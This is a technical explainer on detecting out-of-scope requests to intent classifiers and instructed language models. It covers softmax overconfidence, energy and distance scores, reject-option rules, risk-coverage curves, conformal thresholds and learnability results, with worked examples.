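# Detecting out-of-scope inputs in narrow task models and assistants

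## What is an out-of-scope request, and why does a narrow model answer it anyway?

Out-of-scope detection is the task of recognising requests that fall outside the job a language system is meant to do. Requests within that job are in-scope. Both narrow task models and general models need this detection. Developers train a narrow task model for one job, such as sorting banking requests into 77 types. It is usually small and has a fixed set of possible outputs. A general model is a large language model that can attempt almost any request, but a company can instruct it to do only one job.

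*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a personal-finance assistant. A user asks for an account balance and gets it, then asks how their sports teams are doing and gets a payday date. The assistant had no category for sports, so it picked one it did have. It should have abstained, which means declining to answer, through a fallback message, a refusal or a handover to a person. Such requests are bound to arrive because few users know exactly what a system supports.

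### Why a fixed list produces an answer to everything

An assistant of this kind usually relies on an intent classifier. An intent is the type of action a user wants, such as "check balance", and the developers choose a fixed list of intents and collect example phrasings for each. For every new request the trained classifier computes one raw score per intent (a logit). A function called softmax then turns the raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

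$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, and the system acts on the intent with the largest one.

Suppose a model has three intents, "check balance", "transfer money" and "report lost card", and a request gets raw scores of 2, 0 and 0. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1, "check balance" gets 7.39 / 9.39, or 0.79, and the other two get about 0.11 each. The model has no option for "none of these", so the 0.79 means something like "this is probably a balance request, assuming it is one of the three", and that assumption is false for a question about sports.

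Now suppose the raw scores are -8, -10 and -10. "Check balance" still gets 0.79, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and those haven't changed. The probability is the same even though all three scores are far lower, which might mean the evidence is weak for everything on the list.

This happens in real networks too. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares an image classifier's outputs for two pictures, one of a kind it had trained on and one from an unrelated collection of house numbers. The top softmax probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99. The logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator, which keeps the overall size of the raw scores, was 11.19 for the familiar picture and 7.11 for the unfamiliar one. The raw scores distinguished the two pictures, but softmax removed most of that difference.

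To fix this, developers add a "none of these" label and train the model on examples of it, but those examples have to represent the infinitely many queries that are out-of-scope for any such system (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024, *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*). Out-of-scope examples are also hard to collect. When Larson and colleagues prompted crowd workers for out-of-scope queries, only about 69% of the queries they received were actually out-of-scope.

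Softmax can also produce very high probabilities for meaningless inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average top probability was 91%. They attribute this to softmax's exponential, which turns small gaps between raw scores into large gaps between probabilities. Doubling the scores in the example above to 4, 0 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.79 to 0.96, and multiplying the original scores by five raises it to 0.9999. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf showed that networks whose raw scores are piecewise linear in the input, a very common family, almost always produce high confidence far enough from the training data.

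The top probability can still be useful for comparing inputs, even though 0.79 doesn't mean a 79% chance of being right. "Far enough" in the earlier result can mean inputs scaled up without limit, which users don't send. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) tested ordinary but unfamiliar pictures and found that softmax confidence ranks them below familiar ones in 75 to 99% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They explain that a deep network extracts the features that distinguish its training classes, and an unfamiliar input tends to trigger those features weakly or in odd combinations, which lowers the confidence. When detection failed, it was mainly because the unfamiliar input produced nearly the same final features as a familiar one.

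### Other reasons a request can go wrong

Being out-of-scope is one of five conditions that people often run together, and the right reply differs between them.

A request can be worded unusually and still be in scope, like "nuke all items on my todo list", an in-scope example from Larson and colleagues. Such text may be out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs statistically from the training data, without being out-of-scope. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) classifies out-of-distribution text by what has changed. In a background shift, the subject or style changes but the labels still apply, as when a classifier of film reviews receives book reviews. In a semantic shift, a new class appears, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

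In one of that paper's tests, a classifier trained to tell positive from negative film reviews was 93.8% accurate on film reviews like those it was trained on and 94.4% accurate on reviews of businesses. A detector of unfamiliar text separated the two sets almost perfectly, so rejecting everything it flagged would have discarded thousands of correct answers. But on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy dropped from 90.1% to 67.5% on text from a new source.

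A narrow model can also misclassify an in-scope request. For example, a customer wants to pay a bill and the classifier picks "bill balance". Replying "I can't help with that" would be false, because the system does support the request. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat predicting such errors as a separate problem from spotting foreign inputs, although they try the same score, the classifier's top probability, on both. That score can't be taken at face value here either, since it still averaged 74% on film reviews that their classifier got wrong.

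Some questions have no answer that anyone could give from the information supplied. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, use the example of an owner whose dog has a prescription for 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and who asks how much to give her, without mentioning her weight. For a veterinary assistant this is squarely in-scope, and the best reply asks what the dog weighs. Their benchmark groups such cases into six scenarios:

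- questions with no known answer
- questions built on a false premise
- questions about events after the model's training
- questions that depend on personal viewpoint
- questions whose context lacks a needed detail
- questions where it is unclear what the user wants

Whether a request is out-of-scope is a separate question from whether it is harmful. A maths question put to a medical scheduling assistant is out-of-scope but harmless, whereas asking a banking assistant for another customer's account details is harmful even though the subject is ordinary banking. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, call the ability to stay within an assigned purpose "operational safety", to distinguish it from the usual concern with models helping people to hurt themselves or others. They argue that the two are connected, because an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question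 has lost control in a way that may signal weak guardrails elsewhere. That is plausible, but a model could easily answer stray maths questions and still refuse dangerous ones, so the connection needs evidence.

Existing taxonomies of refusal overlap with scope but don't quite isolate it. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) gives three grounds for abstaining: the query is unanswerable, the model lacks confidence in its response, or the query or response conflicts with human values. In *The Art of Saying No*, Brahman, Kumar and colleagues (2024) distinguish incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate and unsafe requests, of which "unsupported" is closest to out-of-scope. The sports question is answerable and harmless, and a general model might be rightly confident about its answer. It is out-of-scope only because of what the finance company set out to offer, and the same question would be in-scope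 for a sports app. A detector therefore needs some representation of what the system is for, as well as the question itself.

### Near and far

Out-of-scope requests vary widely in how closely they resemble in-scope ones. A far out-of-scope request concerns a different subject or is a different kind of text, as when a customer asks a bank's assistant for an online TV show. A near out-of-scope request shares the subject and style of in-scope requests but has a different intent. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that handles only transfers and receives "What is in my bank accounts?"

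Out-of-scope requests are usually harder to catch when they closely resemble in-scope ones. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) mentions a citizen who asks the wrong public administration to renew a document. The request could be worded exactly like those the right administration receives every day.

In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) removed some banking intents from the training list, choosing ones that resembled those that remained, and then tested classifiers on requests with the removed intents. The confidence scores for these requests were close to those for in-scope requests, or overlapped with them. To check whether shared vocabulary was the cause, the researchers blanked out the most common overlapping words. The classifier still gave some confident wrong answers, so shared keywords evidently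 weren't the whole cause. In one request, a user asked what day a water bill was due, an intent absent from the list. With "bill", "pay", "need" and "know" blanked out, little remained beyond "what day" and "my water", but the classifier chose "bill balance" with a confidence of 0.84. It assigned a similarly stripped request about improving a credit score to "credit limit change" with a confidence of 0.86.

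Whether a request is near or far also depends on the system. Larson and colleagues describe their out-of-scope queries as similar in style, and often in topic, to the requests their broad assistant supports. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of those queries against narrower systems and found that only four were related to banking and none to credit cards. A bank may therefore learn very little from a detector's success on these queries about how the detector will handle the hardest requests.

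### Counting the mistakes

Most detectors work by computing a score, a number for how in-scope an input looks, and comparing it with a threshold, the cut-off below which the system abstains. The top softmax probability can serve as the score. Suppose a detector of this sort handles 1,100 requests as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Answered | Turned away | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In-scope requests | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
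| Out-of-scope requests | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Out-of-scope recall is the share of out-of-scope requests that the detector catches, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Out-of-scope precision is the share of rejections that are correct, here 60 of 110, or 55%. The false rejection rate is the share of in-scope requests that are wrongly rejected, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Overall accuracy, the share of all requests correctly accepted or rejected, is nearly useless for this purpose because the detector scores 92% and a system that never rejected anything would score 91%.

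Precision also depends heavily on how common out-of-scope requests are. If there were only 10 and the detector behaved the same way, it would catch 6 while still rejecting 50 good requests, and precision would fall to 11%. Larson and colleagues chose to report recall because they consider a miss, which gets a completely wrong response, worse than a false rejection, which only prompts the user to try again. That seems right for a chatbot with a polite fallback message, but less clearly right where each rejection sends a customer to a telephone queue.

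All these figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-scope input ranks as more out-of-scope than a randomly chosen in-scope one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose three in-scope requests have confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70, and two out-of-scope requests have confidences of 0.90 and 0.55. The out-of-scope request has the lower confidence in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

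A system with a good AUROC can still perform poorly in use, so researchers often also report the false alarm rate at 95% recall (FAR95 or FPR95). However, they use the name for two opposite quantities. Liu, Owens and colleagues and Liu, Zhan and colleagues set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of in-scope inputs, then report the share of out-of-scope inputs that it also accepts. The table above uses that threshold, so its value would be 40%. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* instead sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of out-of-scope inputs, then reports the share of in-scope inputs that it also flags. That number can't be read from the table, because the detector there catches only 60% of out-of-scope inputs. Lower is better under both conventions, but the values aren't comparable. As an example of how much AUROC and this rate can differ,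 the softmax baseline in the energy paper had an average AUROC of 0.91 on one set of image tests, yet it accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images when it accepted 95% of the familiar ones.

### Two ways to make a system narrow

The finance assistant's scope is a fixed list of intents that its developers chose. They trained its classifier on examples of each intent, which taught it to tell the intents apart but not to recognize a request that matches none of them.

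With a general model, the developers write the scope down. The prompt in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) lists the supported intents and includes an instruction to return the label "UNK" if the last utterance fits none of them. Adding this option takes a line of text and no collected examples. Lei and colleagues go further and give each of their 21 test assistants a role, allowed and forbidden behaviours, a fallback reply, and rules for resisting users who try to talk it out of its instructions.

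Systems built on general models still use intent lists. Arora and colleagues note that developers now use intent detection to choose which knowledge source or software tool the model should call, so a wrong intent can send a capable model to the wrong documents.

A classifier can only choose from its list, so it wrongly answers the sports question with a payday date. A general model instructed to handle only finance can still produce any text, so it may wrongly give a fluent and even correct answer about last night's match. The user may not see that as a mistake, so complaints are a poor way for the company to find out about it.

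## When should a model decline to answer?

Whether a model should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and on what its mistakes cost. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 10 and abstaining costs 1. If $p$ is the chance that the model's best answer is right, answering costs $10(1-p)$ on average. The model should therefore answer only when

$$10(1-p) \le 1, \quad\text{or}\quad p \ge 0.9.$$

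Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 10, abstaining has a loss of 1, and a correct answer has none. If the model's answer is correct with probability $p = 0.8$, answering has an expected loss of 2, twice that of abstaining. In general, the model should answer only when $p$ is above a threshold, which is 1 minus the loss from abstaining divided by the loss from a wrong answer, or 0.9 here. If each abstention sends a customer to a telephone queue and has a loss of 4, the threshold drops to 0.6. If abstaining is as bad as a wrong answer, the model should always answer.

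Researchers call this Chow's rule, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the underlying cost model to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold $p$ is on, so a model needn't distinguish 0.92 from 0.99. But errors near the threshold do matter. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A bank whose classifier is overconfident about "bill balance" could require more confidence for that intent than for others.

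### Allowing for out-of-scope requests

The $p$ in Chow's rule is the overall chance of being right, whereas a softmax probability assumes that the request matches something on the list. Let $q$ be the chance that a request is out-of-scope, and let $s$ be the chance that the best intent is right if the request is in-scope. Every intent is wrong for an out-of-scope request, so

$$p = (1-q)\,s.$$

Suppose the chance that a request is out-of-scope is $q = 0.3$ and the softmax value is $s = 0.95$. The chance of being right is then $p = 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665$. The softmax value passes the 0.9 threshold, but $p$ does not, so the system should abstain. Answering has an expected loss of 3.35, of which 3.00 comes from the chance that the request is out-of-scope and 0.35 from the chance of picking the wrong intent. Even complete certainty about the intent would raise $p$ only to 0.7. At $s = 0.95$, the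 system should answer only if $q$ is below about 0.05.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) shows that a softmax threshold can make arbitrarily bad decisions. In one example with three intents, one request has a 0.3 chance of matching each intent and a 0.1 chance of matching none, while another has a 0.1 chance of matching each and a 0.7 chance of matching none. A perfectly trained softmax classifier gives each intent a probability of one third for both requests, so no threshold on the top probability can separate them.

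A system therefore needs an estimate of $q$ as well as $s$. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive the best way to combine the two kinds of doubt when developers set a minimum share of in-scope requests that the system must accept. Apart from ties, the system should abstain when

$$r(x) + w\,g(x) > \lambda.$$

Here $r(x)$ is the expected error if the request $x$ is in-scope, which equals $1-s$ when every wrong intent counts equally. The ratio $g(x)$ is how much more typical $x$ is of out-of-scope traffic than of in-scope traffic. The weight $w$ depends on the relative harm of answering out-of-scope requests and on the required acceptance share, and $\lambda$ is the threshold. A method that uses only one of $r(x)$ and $g(x)$ is generally not optimal.

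To get from $g$ to $q$, developers also need to know how common out-of-scope requests are. If such requests make up 10% of traffic, the $q$ of 0.3 in the example corresponds to a $g$ of about 3.9. If they make up 1%, the same $g$ gives a $q$ of about 0.04 and a $p$ of about 0.91, so the system should answer. A threshold that suits one company's traffic can therefore be wrong for another company with the same list of intents.

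### Coverage and selective risk

Developers often can't put a price on each mistake. They can instead measure how the error rate changes as a model answers fewer requests, which is the approach of selective prediction. El-Yaniv and Wiener described the trade-off in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv used the top softmax probability as the score in 2017. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, give the usual formulas. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the model answers request $i$ and 0 if it abstains, and let $e_i$ be 1 if its answer is or would be wrong. For $N$ requests,

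$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i a_i e_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

The table below applies them to ten invented requests, sorted by confidence. Each row shows the result if the model answers that request and all those above it. The last column uses the penalties from the start of the section, 10 for each wrong answer and 1 for each abstention.

| Confidence | Model's answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
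|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% | 9 |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% | 8 |
| 0.95 | wrong (out-of-scope) | 30% | 33% | 17 |
| 0.93 | right | 40% | 25% | 16 |
| 0.90 | right | 50% | 20% | 15 |
| 0.84 | right | 60% | 17% | 14 |
| 0.76 | wrong | 70% | 29% | 23 |
| 0.66 | right | 80% | 25% | 22 |
| 0.52 | wrong | 90% | 33% | 31 |
| 0.41 | wrong | 100% | 40% | 40 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. A stricter threshold can make the remaining answers less reliable, though people tend to expect the opposite. In this example, raising the threshold from 0.84 to 0.95 increases the error rate from 17% to 33%, because the confident mistake stays in while correct answers drop out.

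The same mistake makes Chow's rule fail if the developers treat these confidences as the true $p$. With a threshold of 0.9, the model answers five of the ten requests, for a total cost of 15, whereas abstaining on all ten would cost 10. If a separate detector caught the out-of-scope request, the cost at that threshold would fall to 6.

Researchers summarise a curve in one number by taking the area under it, where lower is better. Averaging the ten risks in the table gives roughly 0.22. If the same answers were perfectly ordered, all six right answers would come first, and the average would be about 0.11.

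### Why real curves fall short of the ideal

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study the distance between a model's actual curve and the one it would have with perfect ordering. At 60% coverage in the table, a perfect ordering would give no errors, so the gap is 17 percentage points. They prove that the gap is at most the sum of five terms, which come from different problems:

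- Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier gets some of them wrong. "Problem with my card" could fit several banking intents.
- The model may be too simple to learn the best available answer.
- The confidence score may rank inputs in the wrong order.
- Developers measure the curve and choose the threshold on a limited number of examples, which adds random error.
- Training may end before the model fits the data as well as it could, or the inputs in use may differ from those in training.

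The terms interact, so they don't divide the gap into five exact shares. For example, a stronger model often makes fewer errors and also ranks them better.

The ranking term explains why calibration, a popular remedy, does little to narrow the gap. Calibration adjusts confidences so that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. If the adjustment keeps inputs in the same order of confidence, the model answers the same inputs at any given coverage, and the curve doesn't move. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on photographs in 100 classes, with three sizes of image classifier. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one constant before softmax, which can slightly reorder inputs when there are more than two classes. It made the confidences much better calibrated but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks narrowed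 the gap most, because it changed the ranking.

Calibration still matters for Chow's rule, since a threshold of 0.9 makes sense only if 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right, but it isn't enough. A model that gave all ten requests in the table a confidence of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated on them, because six of its answers are right, but its scores would be useless for choosing which to answer. Sarkar and colleagues describe the top probability as the best possible score for a calibrated classifier, which is true only if "calibrated" has the stronger meaning that the probability is accurate for each individual input.

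Rabanser and Papernot also suggest checking for ranking errors by training a second model to predict when the classifier will be wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, there is room to improve the ranking.

The gap also grew when the inputs changed, for instance when a cancer detector received tissue images from a different hospital. The paper leaves rejecting out-of-distribution inputs to future work. For the out-of-scope request in the table, a better intent classifier wouldn't help by itself, because every intent on the list is wrong. The system has to rank that request lower.

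### Choosing a threshold with split conformal calibration

A developer who has only in-scope examples can still choose a threshold that limits false rejections. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the standard method, split conformal prediction. "Split" refers to keeping the examples for training the model separate from those for setting the threshold. Applied to scope detection with a 5% budget for false rejections, it has four steps:

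1. Train the classifier and choose a score that is higher for requests that look less in-scope, such as 1 minus the top softmax probability.
2. Collect 99 in-scope requests that played no part in training, and compute their scores.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For $n$ scores and a budget $\alpha$, find position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.95, or the 95th score.
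4. Abstain on any new request that scores above it.

Suppose the new request is in-scope and comes from the same source as the 99 calibration requests, so that their order carries no information (statisticians call such data exchangeable). Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 95th calibration score only if it lands in the top five places, which has a probability of 5%.

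*Multi Split Conformal Prediction* (2021) shows that the false rejection rate equals the budget exactly when there are no tied scores and the budget is a multiple of $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration requests. Otherwise the rate is below the budget. With a 5% budget and 50 calibration requests, the cutoff is the 49th score and the false rejection rate is 2 in 51, or 3.9%. With fewer than 19 requests, the same budget allows no rejections.

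This guarantee holds for any score, however bad, so it doesn't tell us how many out-of-scope requests the system will catch. With a random score, the system would falsely reject 5% of in-scope requests and catch only 5% of out-of-scope ones. A good score might catch 90% at the same false rejection rate, but we couldn't distinguish the two cases from the calibration data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which sets a threshold this way, notes that the guarantee applies only to in-distribution data.

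Even the limit on false rejections holds only if future in-scope requests resemble the calibration set. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) stresses that the calibration scores must represent those the system will see in use. If customers start using new slang for old requests, the 5% limit may no longer hold. The limit is also an average over all in-scope requests, so an intent that makes up 2% of these requests could be rejected every time and use up only 2 of the 5 percentage points.

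Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) emphasise in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. A company has only one calibration set, which may give a higher rate. With 99 independent scores and no ties, about one set in twenty produces a true false rejection rate above 9%. With 999 scores, that threshold falls to just over 6%. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) calls such averaged guarantees "not strong" for this reason. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter guarantee that holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, say 95%, but it can catch fewer outliers.

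Out-of-scope requests can also end up in the calibration set. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) studies this problem, which could easily arise if developers take the requests from chat logs without reading them all. Suppose five of the 99 requests are out-of-scope and have the five highest scores. The 95th score then belongs to one of them, and the system will accept any out-of-scope request that scores no higher. It will also reject fewer customers' requests by mistake, so the developers may not notice the problem.

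A company may want to keep the error rate among the answers its model gives within a target. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set a threshold for accepting answers that is meant to do this. Their method needs calibration requests for which someone has marked the model's answers as right or wrong. For each of several candidate thresholds, it counts the errors among the accepted answers and computes an upper bound on the true error rate. It then picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping that bound within the target.

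The allowance for chance can be large. If 4 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 2%. For a single threshold, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 4.5% with an exact calculation and 10.7% with a simpler formula. Testing more thresholds raises these limits. Sometimes no threshold qualifies, and the method reports that the target is unattainable.

Their guarantee can cover out-of-scope requests by counting any answer to one as an error. But the calibration set must then contain the same kinds of out-of-scope requests as future traffic, in the same proportion, and developers of a new system rarely have such a set.

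### Why in-scope examples aren't enough

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method using only in-scope examples can guarantee that it catches out-of-scope requests unless developers assume something about what lies outside the scope.

They consider situations $D$, each consisting of a distribution of in-scope requests, a distribution of out-of-scope requests and a proportion in which they arrive. A training method $A$ sees a sample $S$ of $n$ in-scope examples and produces a detector $A(S)$ that also classifies in-scope requests. Its risk $R_D$ is its average loss from mistakes in situation $D$. Detection is learnable for a family of situations if some method satisfies

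$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_h R_D(h)\big] \le \varepsilon(n)$$

for every situation in the family, where $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The term $\inf_h R_D(h)$ is the lowest risk that any available detector $h$ can approach. In other words, one method must get close to the best possible result in every situation, without knowing which situation it is in.

Fang and colleagues found a condition that learnable detection must meet. Write $\alpha$ for the share of requests that are out-of-scope (no longer the rejection budget), and $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ for the risks on each kind. Then, for every $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1,

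$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

This means that being as good as possible on in-scope requests must not conflict with being as good as possible on out-of-scope ones.

The condition fails when in-scope and out-of-scope requests overlap. Suppose the sentence "I need to renew my document" makes up 10% of the requests a public office should handle and 10% of those meant for another office. Ignoring mistakes about intent, accepting everything gives an in-scope risk of 0 and rejecting everything gives an out-of-scope risk of 0, so the right-hand side is 0. But a detector has to either accept or reject that sentence, and if half of all requests are out of scope, either choice produces a risk of at least 0.05. The better choice depends on how common the misdirected requests are, which the in-scope examples don't reveal.

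A family containing every possible situation includes cases like this, so no method can succeed across all of them, except in trivial cases where the available detectors all accept and reject the same inputs. Measuring success differently doesn't avoid the problem, because Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

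The 2022 paper also shows that detection can remain unlearnable even if no request could be both in-scope and out-of-scope. The proof assumes that the available detectors have limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), that for any given input at least one of them can reject it, and that there is no limit on how many inputs they can accept. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, dropped the restrictions on the detectors and found that detection was still impossible in general. The difficulty is that a new phrasing might be a rare in-scope request or an out-of-scope one. The same training examples are compatible with both, so the method produces the same detector either way.

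Garov and Chaudhuri also found assumptions that make detection possible. One is that every out-of-scope input lies more than a known distance from every in-scope input in the system's numerical representation. A detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an out-of-scope input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all in-scope ones. However, there may be no fixed number of examples that is enough in every situation unless the in-scope region is also bounded in size. Such a distance is plausible for far out-of-scope requests, but much less so for near ones.

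### What a known list of intents changes

Developers of a narrow task model know their list of intents, so they don't need a method that works for every conceivable scope. The result in the 2022 paper closest to this case assumes that only a finite number of in-scope distributions are possible and that the space of inputs is bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each in-scope distribution, there is a single detector that is nearly as good as possible on the in-scope requests and also on every out-of-scope distribution that might accompany them.

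For a fixed list of intents, the theorem therefore allows a good detector, as long as in-scope and out-of-scope requests don't share the same wording and the model is flexible enough to represent the boundary between them. But neither the names of 77 intents nor a few hundred example phrasings specify that boundary for every sentence a customer might type. The missing information has to come from other sources, such as written descriptions of the intents, a model's existing knowledge of language, or real user requests.

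Live traffic is a practical source of out-of-scope examples, and developers don't have to label it. Franc and colleagues prove that in-scope examples alone are also insufficient for the combined problem of avoiding wrong intents and rejecting out-of-scope requests. They propose recording the inputs a deployed system receives, an unsorted mixture of in-scope and out-of-scope, and training a second classifier to tell this mixture from known in-scope examples. Suppose 10% of the recorded traffic is out-of-scope, and a type of request is three times as common in the recordings as in the in-scope examples. If $g$ is how many times as common that type is among out-of-scope inputs as among in-scope ones, then $3 = 0.9 + 0.1g$. So $g$ is 21, and the request is probably out-of-scope. In their experiments, this method outperformed existing detectors that use only in-scope data. But it can only estimate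 $g$ for the kinds of request in the recordings, so developers would need to repeat the process as users make new kinds.

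## Which signals reveal an out-of-scope request to a small model?

A small intent classifier processes a request in three steps, and an out-of-scope detector can use the output of any of them. An encoder first converts the text into a list of numbers called an embedding, which should be similar for requests with similar meanings. A final layer then converts the embedding into one raw score per intent, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities. Much of the research on small classifiers uses BERT, a 2018 language model whose base version gives 768 numbers per request. BERT is pre-trained on general text, and developers usually fine-tune it by continuing its training on their own labelled requests.

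The later steps discard information. A bank's classifier reduces a 768-number embedding to 77 raw scores even before softmax, so the embedding may contain signs of an out-of-scope request that are missing from the probabilities.

### Confidence and energy

The simplest score is the top softmax probability, $\max_i p_i$, and the system abstains when this score is low. This assumes that the classifier spreads its probability across several intents when a request is out of scope. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the assumption on text by leaving some subjects out of training. A classifier trained on news stories about 40 subjects had an AUROC of 0.95 for detecting stories about 12 omitted subjects. A classifier trained on posts from 15 online discussion groups had an AUROC of only 0.75 for detecting posts from 5 omitted groups.

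The energy score uses the raw scores before softmax removes their level:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

In the first section, raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 and raw scores of -8, -10 and -10 both gave "check balance" a probability of 0.79. The logarithm of the sum is 2.24 for the first set and -7.76 for the second, so the energies are -2.24 and 7.76. Lower energy means more familiar, and any threshold between these values accepts the first request and rejects the second. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu and colleagues give the exact relation between the two scores:

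$$\log \max_i p_i = \max_i z_i + E(x)$$

For the two requests, this is 2 - 2.24 and -8 + 7.76, which both equal -0.24, the logarithm of 0.79. A familiar input tends to have a high top raw score and a low energy, so adding them cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Energy also treats ambiguous requests differently from top probability. Suppose "problem with my card" gets raw scores of 2, 2 and 0 because it fits two intents equally well. Its top probability falls to 0.47, which makes it look out-of-scope, but its energy is -2.76, which makes it look even more familiar than the first request. The request is in-scope, and the system should ask which problem the customer means.

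Energy's weakness is that ordinary training doesn't directly set the overall level of the raw scores. Adding 10 to all of them changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of in-scope inputs anyway, because it raises the raw score of the correct class, which usually dominates the sum. But nothing in this training raises the energy of out-of-scope requests. A question about a water bill could get raw scores of 6, 0 and 0 if its words strongly suggest "bill balance". Its energy would be -6.0, so it would look more in-scope than a genuine balance request.

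In tests on photographs, replacing softmax confidence with energy reduced the average share of unfamiliar pictures accepted from 51% to 33%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The average AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, and for pictures of house numbers, the source of the example in the first section, it fell from 0.919 to 0.910. Using energy takes little compute and often helps, but that example overstates the benefit.

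### Distance from known requests

Distance scores go back to the embedding and compare it with the embeddings of the training requests. They assume that in-scope requests lie near the training examples and that other requests do not. For a new embedding $h$, common choices are:

- Cosine distance, $1 - \cos(h, \mu_c)$, which depends on the angle between $h$ and the average embedding $\mu_c$ of intent $c$ and ignores their lengths.
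- Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)}$, which measures how far $h$ is from the average relative to how much the examples usually vary in that direction. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records that variation.
- Nearest-neighbour distance, $\lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$, where $h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training example.

With the first two, the detector takes the smallest distance to any intent.

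Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and one intent had training examples at (2, 2.5), (2, 3.5), (6, 2.5) and (6, 3.5). Their average is (4, 3). Their variance is 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, so the Mahalanobis distance is $\sqrt{\Delta x^2/4 + \Delta y^2/0.25}$. The table gives the distances for four new requests, with $k = 1$ for the nearest neighbour and straight-line distance for comparison.

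| Request | Straight line to average | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Nearest example |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A at (7, 3) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.028 | 1.1 |
| B at (4, 4.5) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.020 | 2.2 |
| C at (8, 6) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 0 | 3.2 |
| D at (4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |

Request A is twice as far from the average as B in a straight line, but A is less unusual by Mahalanobis distance because the training examples are spread out horizontally. C has the same direction as the average, so its cosine distance is zero, even though it is the strangest request by every other measure. D lies on the average, where there are no examples, and only the nearest-neighbour distance shows this. Such a gap could arise if customers phrase one intent in two very different ways. Mahalanobis distance assumes a single oval cloud per intent, so it treats the middle of the gap as the most typical point.

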